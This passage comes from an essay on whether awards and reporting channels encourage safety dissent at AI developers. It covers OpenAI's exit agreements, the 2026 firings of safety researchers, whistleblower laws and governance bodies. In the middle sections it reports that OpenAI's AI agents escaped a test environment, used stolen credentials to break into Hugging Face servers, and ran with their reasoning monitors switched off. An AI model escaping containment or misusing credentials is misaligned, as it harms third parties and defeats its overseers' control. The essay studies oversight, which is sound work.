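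AFSA has given up to four dissent awards a year since 1968, some of them shared, so there could be well over 100 winners, far more than the NRC's handful of DPO filers. A researcher could match each winner with colleagues of the same rank, specialty and previous ratings, and use State Department records to compare their promotions over the next ten years. This would give diplomats a better estimate of the career risk of dissent than a few famous stories do, but it would not isolate the effect of the award, since the dissent came first.

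## What is known about speaking up at AI developers

The 2018 jackass trophy is still the best-known award for safety dissent at an AI developer, and it is unclear whether any developer gives one regularly now. Most of the public evidence is about reporting channels, dismissals and lawsuits. Companies also publish too little for outsiders to tell whether their channels work. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI staff who want to speak up, made this complaint in a 2025 appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. At the time, no major AI company published data on how well its reporting system worked or what came of the reports.

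This makes it impossible to apply the five tests to any AI developer. Even the flawed figures on NHS guardians tell outsiders more.

### Surveys of AI staff

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by Movchan, a marketing agency. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity.

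How informative this result is depends on who answered. "AI workers" could mean people who train models at a large developer or people who add chatbots to shopping websites. The question also combined safety with capability and accuracy, so it would count someone who didn't challenge a colleague's inflated sales claim.

Even if the 82% is right, it isn't unusual. Milliken and colleagues interviewed employees in ordinary jobs, and 85% had felt unable to raise something with a boss. Questions about whether something has ever happened also tend to produce high percentages. If an engineer has a concern in 40 meetings and an independent 4% chance of keeping quiet in each, there is an 80% chance that she keeps quiet at least once and a 48% chance that she does so more than once, which is not far from the survey's results. The survey is therefore compatible both with a workforce that speaks up 96%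 of the time and with one that speaks up about small things but never about launches.

The fear of being blacklisted is the concern most relevant to awards. An award might reassure staff about their own employer, but not much about how other companies would treat them. It might even increase that fear by identifying the dissenter to every other company in a small industry.

Better evidence may come from a survey of AI insiders that AIWI developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. It should reach more of the right people, though those who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey may be more worried than their colleagues. AIWI has also interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, and says that many don't know, understand or trust their companies' reporting channels. "Many" is imprecise, and AIWI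 campaigns for better channels, but nurses and railroad workers made similar complaints about their own channels.

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern about safety among workers at leading labs. The report's co-author said that the level of concern "is difficult to overstate". This doesn't measure how many workers stay silent, because those who are worried may be voicing their concerns.

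### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). AIWI estimates that equity at 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it.

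The engineer in the earlier example faced a 2% chance of losing $1 million, whereas Kokotajlo was given a document that explicitly linked his equity to his silence. If he thought he had even a 50% chance of losing that equity, his expected loss was about $1 million, or 5,000 times the value of the $200 plaque. He refused anyway, so some people evidently care enough about speaking freely to risk a lot of money. They may be rare, since AIWI cites a post on the online forum LessWrong according to which similar agreements had bound more than 500 former OpenAI employees.

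In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

A month later, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's contracts could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal regulators. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they also said the contracts made employees waive their right to whistleblower payments. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

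The episode suggests that an award alone is unlikely to do much. OpenAI could have given a sincere award for dissent every year and still have presented departing staff with terms restricting criticism. The episode also shows that pressure can work, since OpenAI changed the terms once the public knew about them.

### The dismissals of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove this was retaliation, and by the same reasoning almost nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out.

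Three safety researchers were then dismissed at once in the autumn. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

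News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team. A week later the three published a letter, and each gave an account of what OpenAI had told them. These accounts come from *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for whistleblowers.

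| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening the email within minutes |

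OpenAI gives a different account. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not specify what each person had done.

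The researchers wrote that the firings, and the way the company talked about them, had made remaining staff "afraid to speak". The researchers may well be right, but they had already left the company, and nobody has published a count of objections before and after the firings.

Firings like these could frighten staff even if OpenAI was fully justified. Suppose a tolerant leader has a 5% chance in any year of firing a safety researcher in disputed circumstances, always for real misconduct. An intolerant leader has the same 5% chance, plus a 10% chance of doing it to punish dissent. Staff can't see the evidence, so they can't tell the two kinds of firing apart. If they initially thought there was a 50% chance that their leader was tolerant, one such firing would lower that to 25%. With the earlier figures for each kind of leader, the engineer's estimated risk of retaliation would rise from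 2% to 2.75%, and his expected loss from $20,000 to $27,500.

These numbers are invented, but the effect comes from the secrecy and doesn't depend on OpenAI having done anything wrong. OpenAI has reasons for secrecy, including the privacy of the people it fired and the risk of a lawsuit. A company also has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and its safety staff may know the most dangerous ones. If working on safety made someone impossible to fire, some people would abuse that. An independent person who could see the evidence and tell staff whether it supported the dismissal would remove much of the problem without publishing anything sensitive.

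Public praise for openness seems to have done little to reassure the three researchers. On 12 September, less than three weeks before news of the firings broke, Altman had said that giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have was "a great idea". Staff who heard both will probably give more weight to the researchers' story.

### What founder pressure can look like

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a less visible kind of pressure in testimony for Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati said Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared one new model to skip this review. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.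 She also said Altman had undermined her and set executives against one another. The article doesn't include a reply from Altman.

If Murati's account is right, the pressure involved no threat. Once a chief executive says that the lawyers approve, the question seems settled, and anyone who still wants the review looks like an obstacle. An employee who insisted on it would be suggesting that the chief executive was mistaken or lying. A chief technology officer can ask the lawyers herself, but a junior tester might not know whom to ask and might be afraid to.

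Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and was testifying in a case brought by another competitor, so her account deserves some caution. But she was under oath, and her account fits the reason OpenAI's board gave for removing Altman in November 2023, that he "was not consistently candid" with it.

Altman returned within days, after staff protested and Microsoft, a major investor, intervened. His return shows how hard it can be to overrule a chief executive. It also shows that pressure not to speak up can come from colleagues as well as from the top. An OpenAI employee who objects to one of Altman's decisions may be objecting to someone many of their colleagues fought to bring back, whether out of loyalty or because they feared for the company and their equity.

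Any retaliation at xAI may have come from a supervisor rather than from Elon Musk. Devin Kim, one of the company's first engineers, sued it in June 2026, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored that expectation and rejected Kim's proposals. Ba allegedly fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

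These are one side's allegations in a claim for damages. If they are true, even a sincere award from Musk would not have protected Kim, because the person who controlled his job disagreed with Musk about safety. About a week before the lawsuit, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced Kim as its new president, so being blacklisted by AI companies need not end a career in AI safety. It might still shut someone out of jobs building AI, which are the ones that come with equity.

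### Staff who speak openly

Even so, fear does not silence everyone in the industry, and many AI employees criticise their companies' plans in public. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Signing the letter was safer than voicing most dissent. Suppose the signatories worked for five companies and each company's leader punished two of them. Each signatory's risk of punishment would be about 0.9%, less than half the 2% risk at which the engineer stayed quiet. The letter also asked a government to act on the whole industry, so no chief executive had to postpone a launch or let a competitor get ahead. A leader could agree with all of it and still be furious with an employee who tried to delay next week's release.

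International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, describes a small group of elite researchers who publicly criticise their employers and push executives towards stronger safety measures. As an example of their influence, it says that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to spend another $25 million on politics. The most sought-after researchers can get pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and considerable freedom to talk about their work.

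Under the decision rule, these people have a lot to lose (*L* is large), but their employers need them so badly that the chance of retaliation (*q*) is tiny. They also have a better chance of changing the decision (*p*). None of this helps a second-year engineer whom the company could replace in a month. A company could have several famous dissenters on its staff and still fail the third test, which is whether junior people speak up as well.

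Others speak up only as they leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and publicly warned about the race to build more powerful AI. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter got more than 100 million views within days and led three senators who had disagreed about AI to back one bill. The speaker of New York's City Council then invited him to testify at a hearing on AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

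Coxon probably influenced politicians more in a week than most internal objections ever have. But he had already given up his job, so colleagues can learn little from his example about what would happen if they objected and stayed. If anything, they may conclude that resigning is the way to get heard, and a company that loses people that way also loses the concerns they would have raised later.

### Policies on paper

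OpenAI has written fairly detailed rules for how staff can speak up. In April 2024 it opened the Integrity Line, a hotline for raising concerns anonymously at any hour. OpenAI says its Raising Concerns Policy covers AI safety, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. The longer version of the policy has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. This separation is useful because a misconduct investigation is meant to establish whether somebody broke a rule, and launching a badly tested model may not break one.

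AIWI called OpenAI's expanded policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). AIWI had given OpenAI detailed suggestions on the previous version, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice. It published the assessment on 27 January 2026, the same month OpenAI dismissed the safety executive.

Anthropic describes three channels for safety concerns, with confidentiality to protect staff from retaliation, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In July 2024 Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. As of November 2025, the institute knew of no reported retaliation at Anthropic or OpenAI since summer 2024, though such a record can quickly go out of date.

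In questionnaire answers published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), some companies said that the people who handle whistleblowers' reports could investigate senior management on their own initiative and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. This is the most relevant promise for dealing with pressure from founders. Such investigators could have asked OpenAI's lawyers whether they had really cleared the model in Murati's story. However, these are the companies' own descriptions, and investigators who find against a founder still need someone with the power to act on the finding.

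Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels.

A good whistleblowing policy doesn't seem to guarantee that staff will keep their concerns inside the company. AIWI collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 of insiders anonymously taking concerns to journalists. Six were about OpenAI, which had published a policy long before its competitors, and five were about xAI. OpenAI's practice might differ from its written policy, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. But OpenAI is also the most famous AI company and has a large staff, so journalists would probably hear more from its insiders even if it treated them well.

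One of the OpenAI cases concerns anonymity. In February 2026 insiders reported that the company's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. They said the team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and work out which employees had seen the leaked information. AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies to confirm any of the cases.

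A company is entitled to look for leaks of its trade secrets, but an employee considering an anonymous hotline may wonder whether the company's search tool could also identify her from the details in her report. NASA can credibly promise secrecy because it erases the names of people who file reports and doesn't employ them. When an employer runs both the hotline and the search tool, staff have to trust it to keep the two separate.

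### What the law protects

Unlike an award, the law can reduce the chance of retaliation or compensate people who suffer it. Most whistleblower laws, though, protect people who report something illegal. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), California already protected employees who report violations of any law, whether to a government agency or inside the company. An engineer who thinks a lawful launch is reckless needs broader protection than this.

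| Law | Who is protected | What the report has to be about |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | A violation of the law |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the most serious safety risks | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees in general | A violation of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
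| Illinois's general whistleblower law | Employees in general | The same two things |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI workers | A violation of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law with protections written for AI staff. Its bar for protection is high, since it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who expected a model to help someone poison 20 people might not qualify. An engineer on a product team might not qualify even if she expected it to help someone poison 2,000, because assessing such risks isn't her job.

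But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to finish certain tests before a release and the chief executive decides to skip them, the company may be breaking the law. An engineer who objects is then reporting a violation, and California's older, broader law may protect her whatever her job is. Her position is much like that of the scrub nurse who halted an operation. The more precisely a company writes down what must happen before a launch, the more staff dissent the law can protect, which unfortunately gives the company a reason to write vaguely.

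SB 53 also comes closer than any award to guaranteeing feedback. Large developers must give covered staff an anonymous internal channel and send each person who makes a report a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. They must also tell directors and officers about the reports at least every quarter, leaving out any director or officer accused in a report. If companies comply, a founder will find it harder to keep an objection from the board.

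New York and Illinois protect employees who report dangers that aren't illegal, and their general laws apply to AI developers as they do to other employers. Illinois widened its law in a similar way to New York's in 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among the states. Most leading US developers are headquartered in California, so these laws help only some of their staff.

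The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance by publishing it. This is sensible, but it addresses staff's awareness of the policy rather than their trust in it.

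Two proposals in Congress would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. The amendment would also cover contractors. By late August neither proposal had become law. Sayidali and colleagues support both proposals but say they leave gaps. One of the three, Karl Koch, founded AIWI, so this assessment comes partly from a campaigner.

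Even under a perfect law, the employee would have to prove what happened. She would usually have to sue after losing her job, as Kim is now doing, against a company with far more money and all the records. A court can also do much less about subtler retaliation than about a dismissal.

### The cases nobody hears about

Almost all of the public cases ended in a resignation, a dismissal or a leak. Successful objections are less likely to become public, because an engineer who persuades a founder to delay a launch by two weeks has no reason to call a journalist, and the company may not want investors to know how close it came to releasing something unsafe.

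Published cases can show that retaliation happens, or at least that credible people believe it does, but they can't show how often dissent succeeds. Suppose that staff at one developer make 200 serious objections in a year. Managers act on 120, reject 75 without punishing anybody and force out the five people who made the rest. Three of those five go to the press, and the public hears only about their cases. If managers had instead acted on 20 objections and rejected 175, the public would have heard about the same three cases.

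Collections of cases can also make speaking up look more successful than it is. AIWI documented six named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies. It says that all six tried internal channels first and that every case led to some change at the company. But AIWI published only 22 of the more than 70 cases it reviewed, and people whose reports change nothing rarely become well-known whistleblowers. One of the six still works for the company where they raised concerns. Another, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but is still unemployed.

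Bad outcomes can also stay hidden, because some people settle and agree to say nothing, some get a worse rating and never learn why, and some consider speaking up but decide against it. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers. Their staff might be unusually content, or they might be unable to complain safely to a journalist, and the public record would look the same in either case.

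## Which award designs could work at an AI developer

An AI developer that wants its staff to speak up could choose from at least six award designs, and a founder could block something in each of them. The last column lists what the company would need before it started.

| Design | Who chooses the winner | What the founder can block | Silence it addresses | How people could game it | What must already be in place |
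|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy from colleagues | Colleagues | The change, but not the trophy | Fear of colleagues' scorn | Popular people win | Colleagues who admire dissent |
| Management award for hazard reports | Managers | The award and the repair | A little of both, for minor hazards | Trivial or copied reports | Someone to read every report |
| Award only after the repair | Whoever checks the repair | The repair, and so the award | Futility | Easy faults, hasty repairs | Time and staff for repairs |
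| Award tied to a formal dissent process | A panel that did not decide the case | The change, unless a board committee can insist | Mainly futility | Empty replies, objections written to win | Deadlines that fall before a launch |
| Award from an outside body | Outside judges | The judges' access to the facts | Some fear, including of a blacklist | Companies nominate harmless cases | Rules on what staff may tell outsiders |
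| Confidential reporting, no public award | Nobody | The change | Fear | Vague or malicious reports | A handler who can keep names from the founder |

For hazard reports, the best choice is probably an award given after the hazard is repaired. For dissent, a formal process with a written answer is more promising, along with a confidential channel for people too frightened to sign their names. In both cases, the award matters less than the repair or written answer that comes before it.

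Colleagues can give a dissenter a trophy without the founder's permission, as Achiam's colleagues did, and a founder who banned the practice would look ridiculous. A trophy makes mockery less likely, but staff learn little from it about how the founder will react to dissent. There is no reason to discourage such trophies, as long as nobody counts them as a safeguard.

A management award for hazard reports would probably lead to more reports, as similar awards seem to have done in hospitals. Some of the extra reports would be worthless, like the cards that oil and gas workers copied from each other. Managers would decide what counts as a hazard, and they might not count a testing schedule that was too short.

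An AI developer could copy Johns Hopkins and give the award only after the reported problem is fixed, such as an internet connection in a sealed test environment. Someone outside the team should check a few months later that the connection is still closed. But this design doesn't work for an objection to a launch date, because the fix is a delay and the founder decides whether to allow it.

A formal dissent process can be slow. The nuclear regulator's, for example, can take ten months. A developer would need to answer objections within days, with a reviewer who doesn't work for the person who wants the launch. Managers could satisfy the rules with an empty answer, so the objector should be able to record whether the answer dealt with the evidence.

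Staff could attach such objections to a document that OpenAI has proposed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about the risks. If an engineer could attach a signed objection, nobody could approve the run without seeing it. OpenAI's proposal does not include this step, but it would work much like the nuclear regulator's non-concurrence process.

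An outside body could honour people a founder never would, as the diplomats' association did with Archer Blood. But its judges would need to know what happened, and much of that is secret at an AI developer. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they asked the company in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without such rules, nominating a colleague for an outside award could become grounds for dismissal.

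### An objection to a launch date

Suppose a founder announces that a model will launch in three weeks, but an engineer knows that testing whether it could help hackers takes five. As in the earlier example, he thinks speaking up has a 10% chance of winning a delay worth $100,000 to him and a 2% chance of costing him $1 million. His expected loss of $20,000 is twice his expected gain of $10,000.

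If his company's only award is a trophy from colleagues, which he values at $200, his expected gain is $10,200 and he says nothing. Suppose he objects anyway at the next all-hands meeting. The founder replies that the date stands, and the model launches with two weeks of tests missing. A month later his colleagues give him the trophy. It may comfort him, but it has had no effect on the launch.

At a company with a formal process, he files a two-page objection on the Tuesday. A reviewer from another department has five working days to answer, and nobody can launch the model before then. The reviewer agrees that one of the unfinished tests matters but finds that the other mostly repeats earlier work. The founder can accept a one-week delay or overrule the reviewer in writing, and both documents go to a board committee that can stop a release. A panel later gives the engineer an award for the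 whole objection, including the half the reviewer rejected.

If he thinks this process gives him a 25% chance of moving the date, his expected gain is $25,200, so he objects even though he is as afraid as before. Any chance above about 20% would be enough. But signing an objection might also make him more of a target. If he thought the process raised his risk from 2% to 2.6%, his expected loss would be $26,000 and he would keep quiet again.

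At a company with confidential reporting and no award, the engineer faces the 2% risk only if the founder works out who he is, so he will report if he thinks the chance of that is below 50%. Four people know the tests are unfinished. If the founder could only guess at random, the chance would be 25%, and the engineer would report. But if he had raised the same point in a meeting the week before, he would be the obvious suspect.

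He also can't argue his case in person without revealing who he is, which may make him less persuasive. If his chance of moving the launch date fell to 4% as a result, he would keep quiet even if the founder had to guess who had raised the concern. The handler would also need to act quickly, because a 30-day wait like the one in the railroad scheme would end after the launch.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026. Months before its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say they were concerned that the newest models weren't being monitored adequately during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's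 restructuring, points out that OpenAI later acknowledged its monitors of the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

These two employees had already spoken up, so an award encouraging them to speak up would not have solved the problem. The executives may have received many other warnings about things that never happened, and better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. But if the executives had been required to answer in writing, there would now be a record of whether they had considered the employees' argument or only the schedule.

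### Who could overrule a founder?

OpenAI's January 2026 policy lets staff take AI safety concerns to its Compliance team, anonymously if they wish. Compliance consults experts and can pass the concern to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision made "with appropriate stakeholder involvement". An objection to a founder's launch date could easily go no further than this, since the founder is clearly an appropriate stakeholder.

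OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised a concern when the review is over, but it does not promise a reasoned answer. For misconduct reports, it aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some kinds of misconduct, it may also contact the reporter 30–45 days after the investigation to ask about retaliation. Its section on AI safety concerns includes no such deadlines or follow-up, but the company could easily extend these practices to safety concerns.

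Staff can also ask OpenAI for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. That could help an engineer who isn't sure whether his worry is justified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this provision but scored the framework at only 25% for a strong speak-up culture, because the framework guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. OpenAI promises both in a separate policy from January 2026.

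OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Kolter was describing his own committee, and it is unclear whether an employee's objection prompted any of these delays. Still, they are better evidence than any award that someone can delay a launch.

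The committee has weaknesses too. Not For Private Gain notes that the committee's members are part-time and found no public evidence that it had its own staff. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. The terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two such directors by late October 2026, a year after OpenAI completed its restructuring.

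Anthropic's arrangement is different. Dario Amodei, who helped give Achiam his trophy, is now one of seven Anthropic founders who together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The company went public in November 2026, and in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when commercial interests conflict with its mission. Part of the answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body whose members have no financial stake in the company.

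The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders elect the other three. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a check on the trust. If the trust fills one designated seat, or removes the director in it without alleging misconduct, a board committee can reject the decision and let employees vote on it. Such a vote could protect an independent director whom staff admire, but it could also help a popular founder, as the staff protest at OpenAI helped Altman in 2023.

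The trust also has some influence over safety decisions. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers and gets regular briefings, according to Anthropic (2026). The board and the trust must both give their approval when the company's case for going ahead depends partly on how little danger its model adds to what others have already created, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes a trust that can stop company decisions. But shortly before the flotation, loops (2026) pointed out in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement wasn't public, so it was hard for outsiders to check how far the trust's powers went.

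Anthropic also updated its policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules in early 2026, so that staff who are unsure whether something is a breach can ask informally. Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy as of November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, although Google promises no retaliation in its code of conduct.

Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust appears to have the power to reverse a dismissal or a bad performance review. They can make an objection more likely to succeed (*p* in the decision rule), but they do much less to reduce the risk to the objector (*q*). A board can remove a chief executive, but that would be a drastic response to one engineer losing a promotion. This power is also limited, since most of the OpenAI directors who removed Altman in 2023 left the board when he returned.

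Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked for clearer rules and a public commitment to openness, but not for their jobs back.

A contract could protect a dissenter better than a board can. AIWI warns that internal policies rarely give employees rights they can enforce, and cites research finding that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that a company's own promises are not enough, though it doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than reporting externally, because most people try internal reporting first.

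A developer could guarantee in writing that anyone it dismisses within two years of a good-faith objection keeps half their equity, unless an outside arbitrator finds serious misconduct. The engineer's possible loss would fall to $500,000 and his expected loss to $10,000. With no other change, he would then object for a gain of $10,200, and the $200 plaque would decide whether he did. Some weak performers would object when they expected to be dismissed, so the arbitrator would have to judge whether the objection was sincere.

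Other proposals would let people report concerns outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators working inside a developer first report a serious concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. They would be protected from retaliation by the developer and by their own employer. The outside steps may be hard to establish while such assessments are voluntary, according to the paper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also considers channels to a company's board or a government body, and notes that covering contractors would improve accountability but cost more.

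Employees could use the same three steps. A founder who controls the first step might take an objection more seriously if employees could also use the second and third. If a launch were three weeks away, each step would need a deadline of days.

### Praise, mistakes and publicity

Public praise conflicts with confidentiality, but a company doesn't have to choose between them before offering an award. OpenAI can already exchange messages with people who report anonymously through its Integrity Line. A company could use a channel like that to offer someone an award without knowing who they are. The person could accept publicly, accept privately, or let the company tell colleagues what the report changed without naming anyone. The last option should be the default, because employees can't freely refuse a ceremony when their manager is waiting for an answer.

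Rewarding dissent that turns out to be wrong is harder to defend to a founder who has lost two weeks to it. But a launch that goes well doesn't prove that the objection was mistaken. Suppose an engineer correctly says that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. He will look like an alarmist 19 times out of 20. A company that honoured only the warnings that came true would pass over 95% of warnings as good as his.

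Judges should choose winners before anyone knows how a launch turned out. They could ask whether the person raised the concern in time, gave evidence and said what would change their mind. These criteria would exclude someone who files the same complaint about every launch. The drawback is that they would also exclude some people who had a correct hunch but couldn't explain it.

Awards also make good publicity, as OpenAI's lawyers realised when they wanted the jury to see the jackass trophy. A company could agree to advertise its award only if it also publishes what happens to objections. According to Transformer, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, has called for companies to commit to publishing statistics on how their internal channels are used and what the outcomes are. Useful figures would include how many objections staff filed, how many changed a decision, how long answers took and how many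 objectors left within two years.

If there are only a few objections a year, these figures could identify the people who made them. The nuclear regulator blacked out its own figures for this reason. A company could reduce the risk by combining several years or letting an outside auditor publish a summary. But it could also make its figures look better by steering awkward objections into informal conversations that nobody counts. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns through normal channels first. This is sensible because people there understand the problem, but it means official counts will miss most disagreements.

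### How a company could test an award

Suppose a developer with 40 teams introduces an award for hazard reports in 20 of them, chosen at random. If each team normally files two reports a quarter, the 20 teams without the award will file about 80 in two quarters. The table shows what the company might see if the award worked. A standard error is the typical size of the gap between the two groups that chance alone would produce, and researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors.

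| What the company counts | Without the award | With the award | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reports, if the award raises them by 50% | 80 | 120 | 2.8 |
| Hazard reports, if the award raises them by 20% | 80 | 96 | 1.2 |
| Formal objections, if the award doubles them | 5 | 10 | 1.3 |

If reports are independent, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum. In the first row, that is √200, or about 14, and the difference is 40. The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise, but it would have to run for nearly three years to have the same chance of detecting a 20% rise. Dissent is too rare to measure this way, because even a doubling could easily be luck.

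Differences between teams would make the results noisier. If the counts had twice the variance expected from chance alone, the gap in the first row would shrink from 2.8 standard errors to 2.0. The company could reduce this noise by pairing similar teams before drawing lots and by comparing each team with its own earlier record. News of the award would also reach the other 20 teams, and if it encouraged them too, the trial would underestimate the effect.

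Report counts are ambiguous, so the company could plant harmless test hazards, such as a fake password in a shared folder or a missing signature on a safety checklist. It would know how many it had planted, so it could measure the share that staff reported. With five hazards in each team, or 100 in each half, a rise from 30% to 50% would be about 2.9 standard errors. Someone independent should keep the list, and staff should know that such tests happen. Planted hazards would not measure dissent, though, because reporting one doesn't require disagreeing with an executive.

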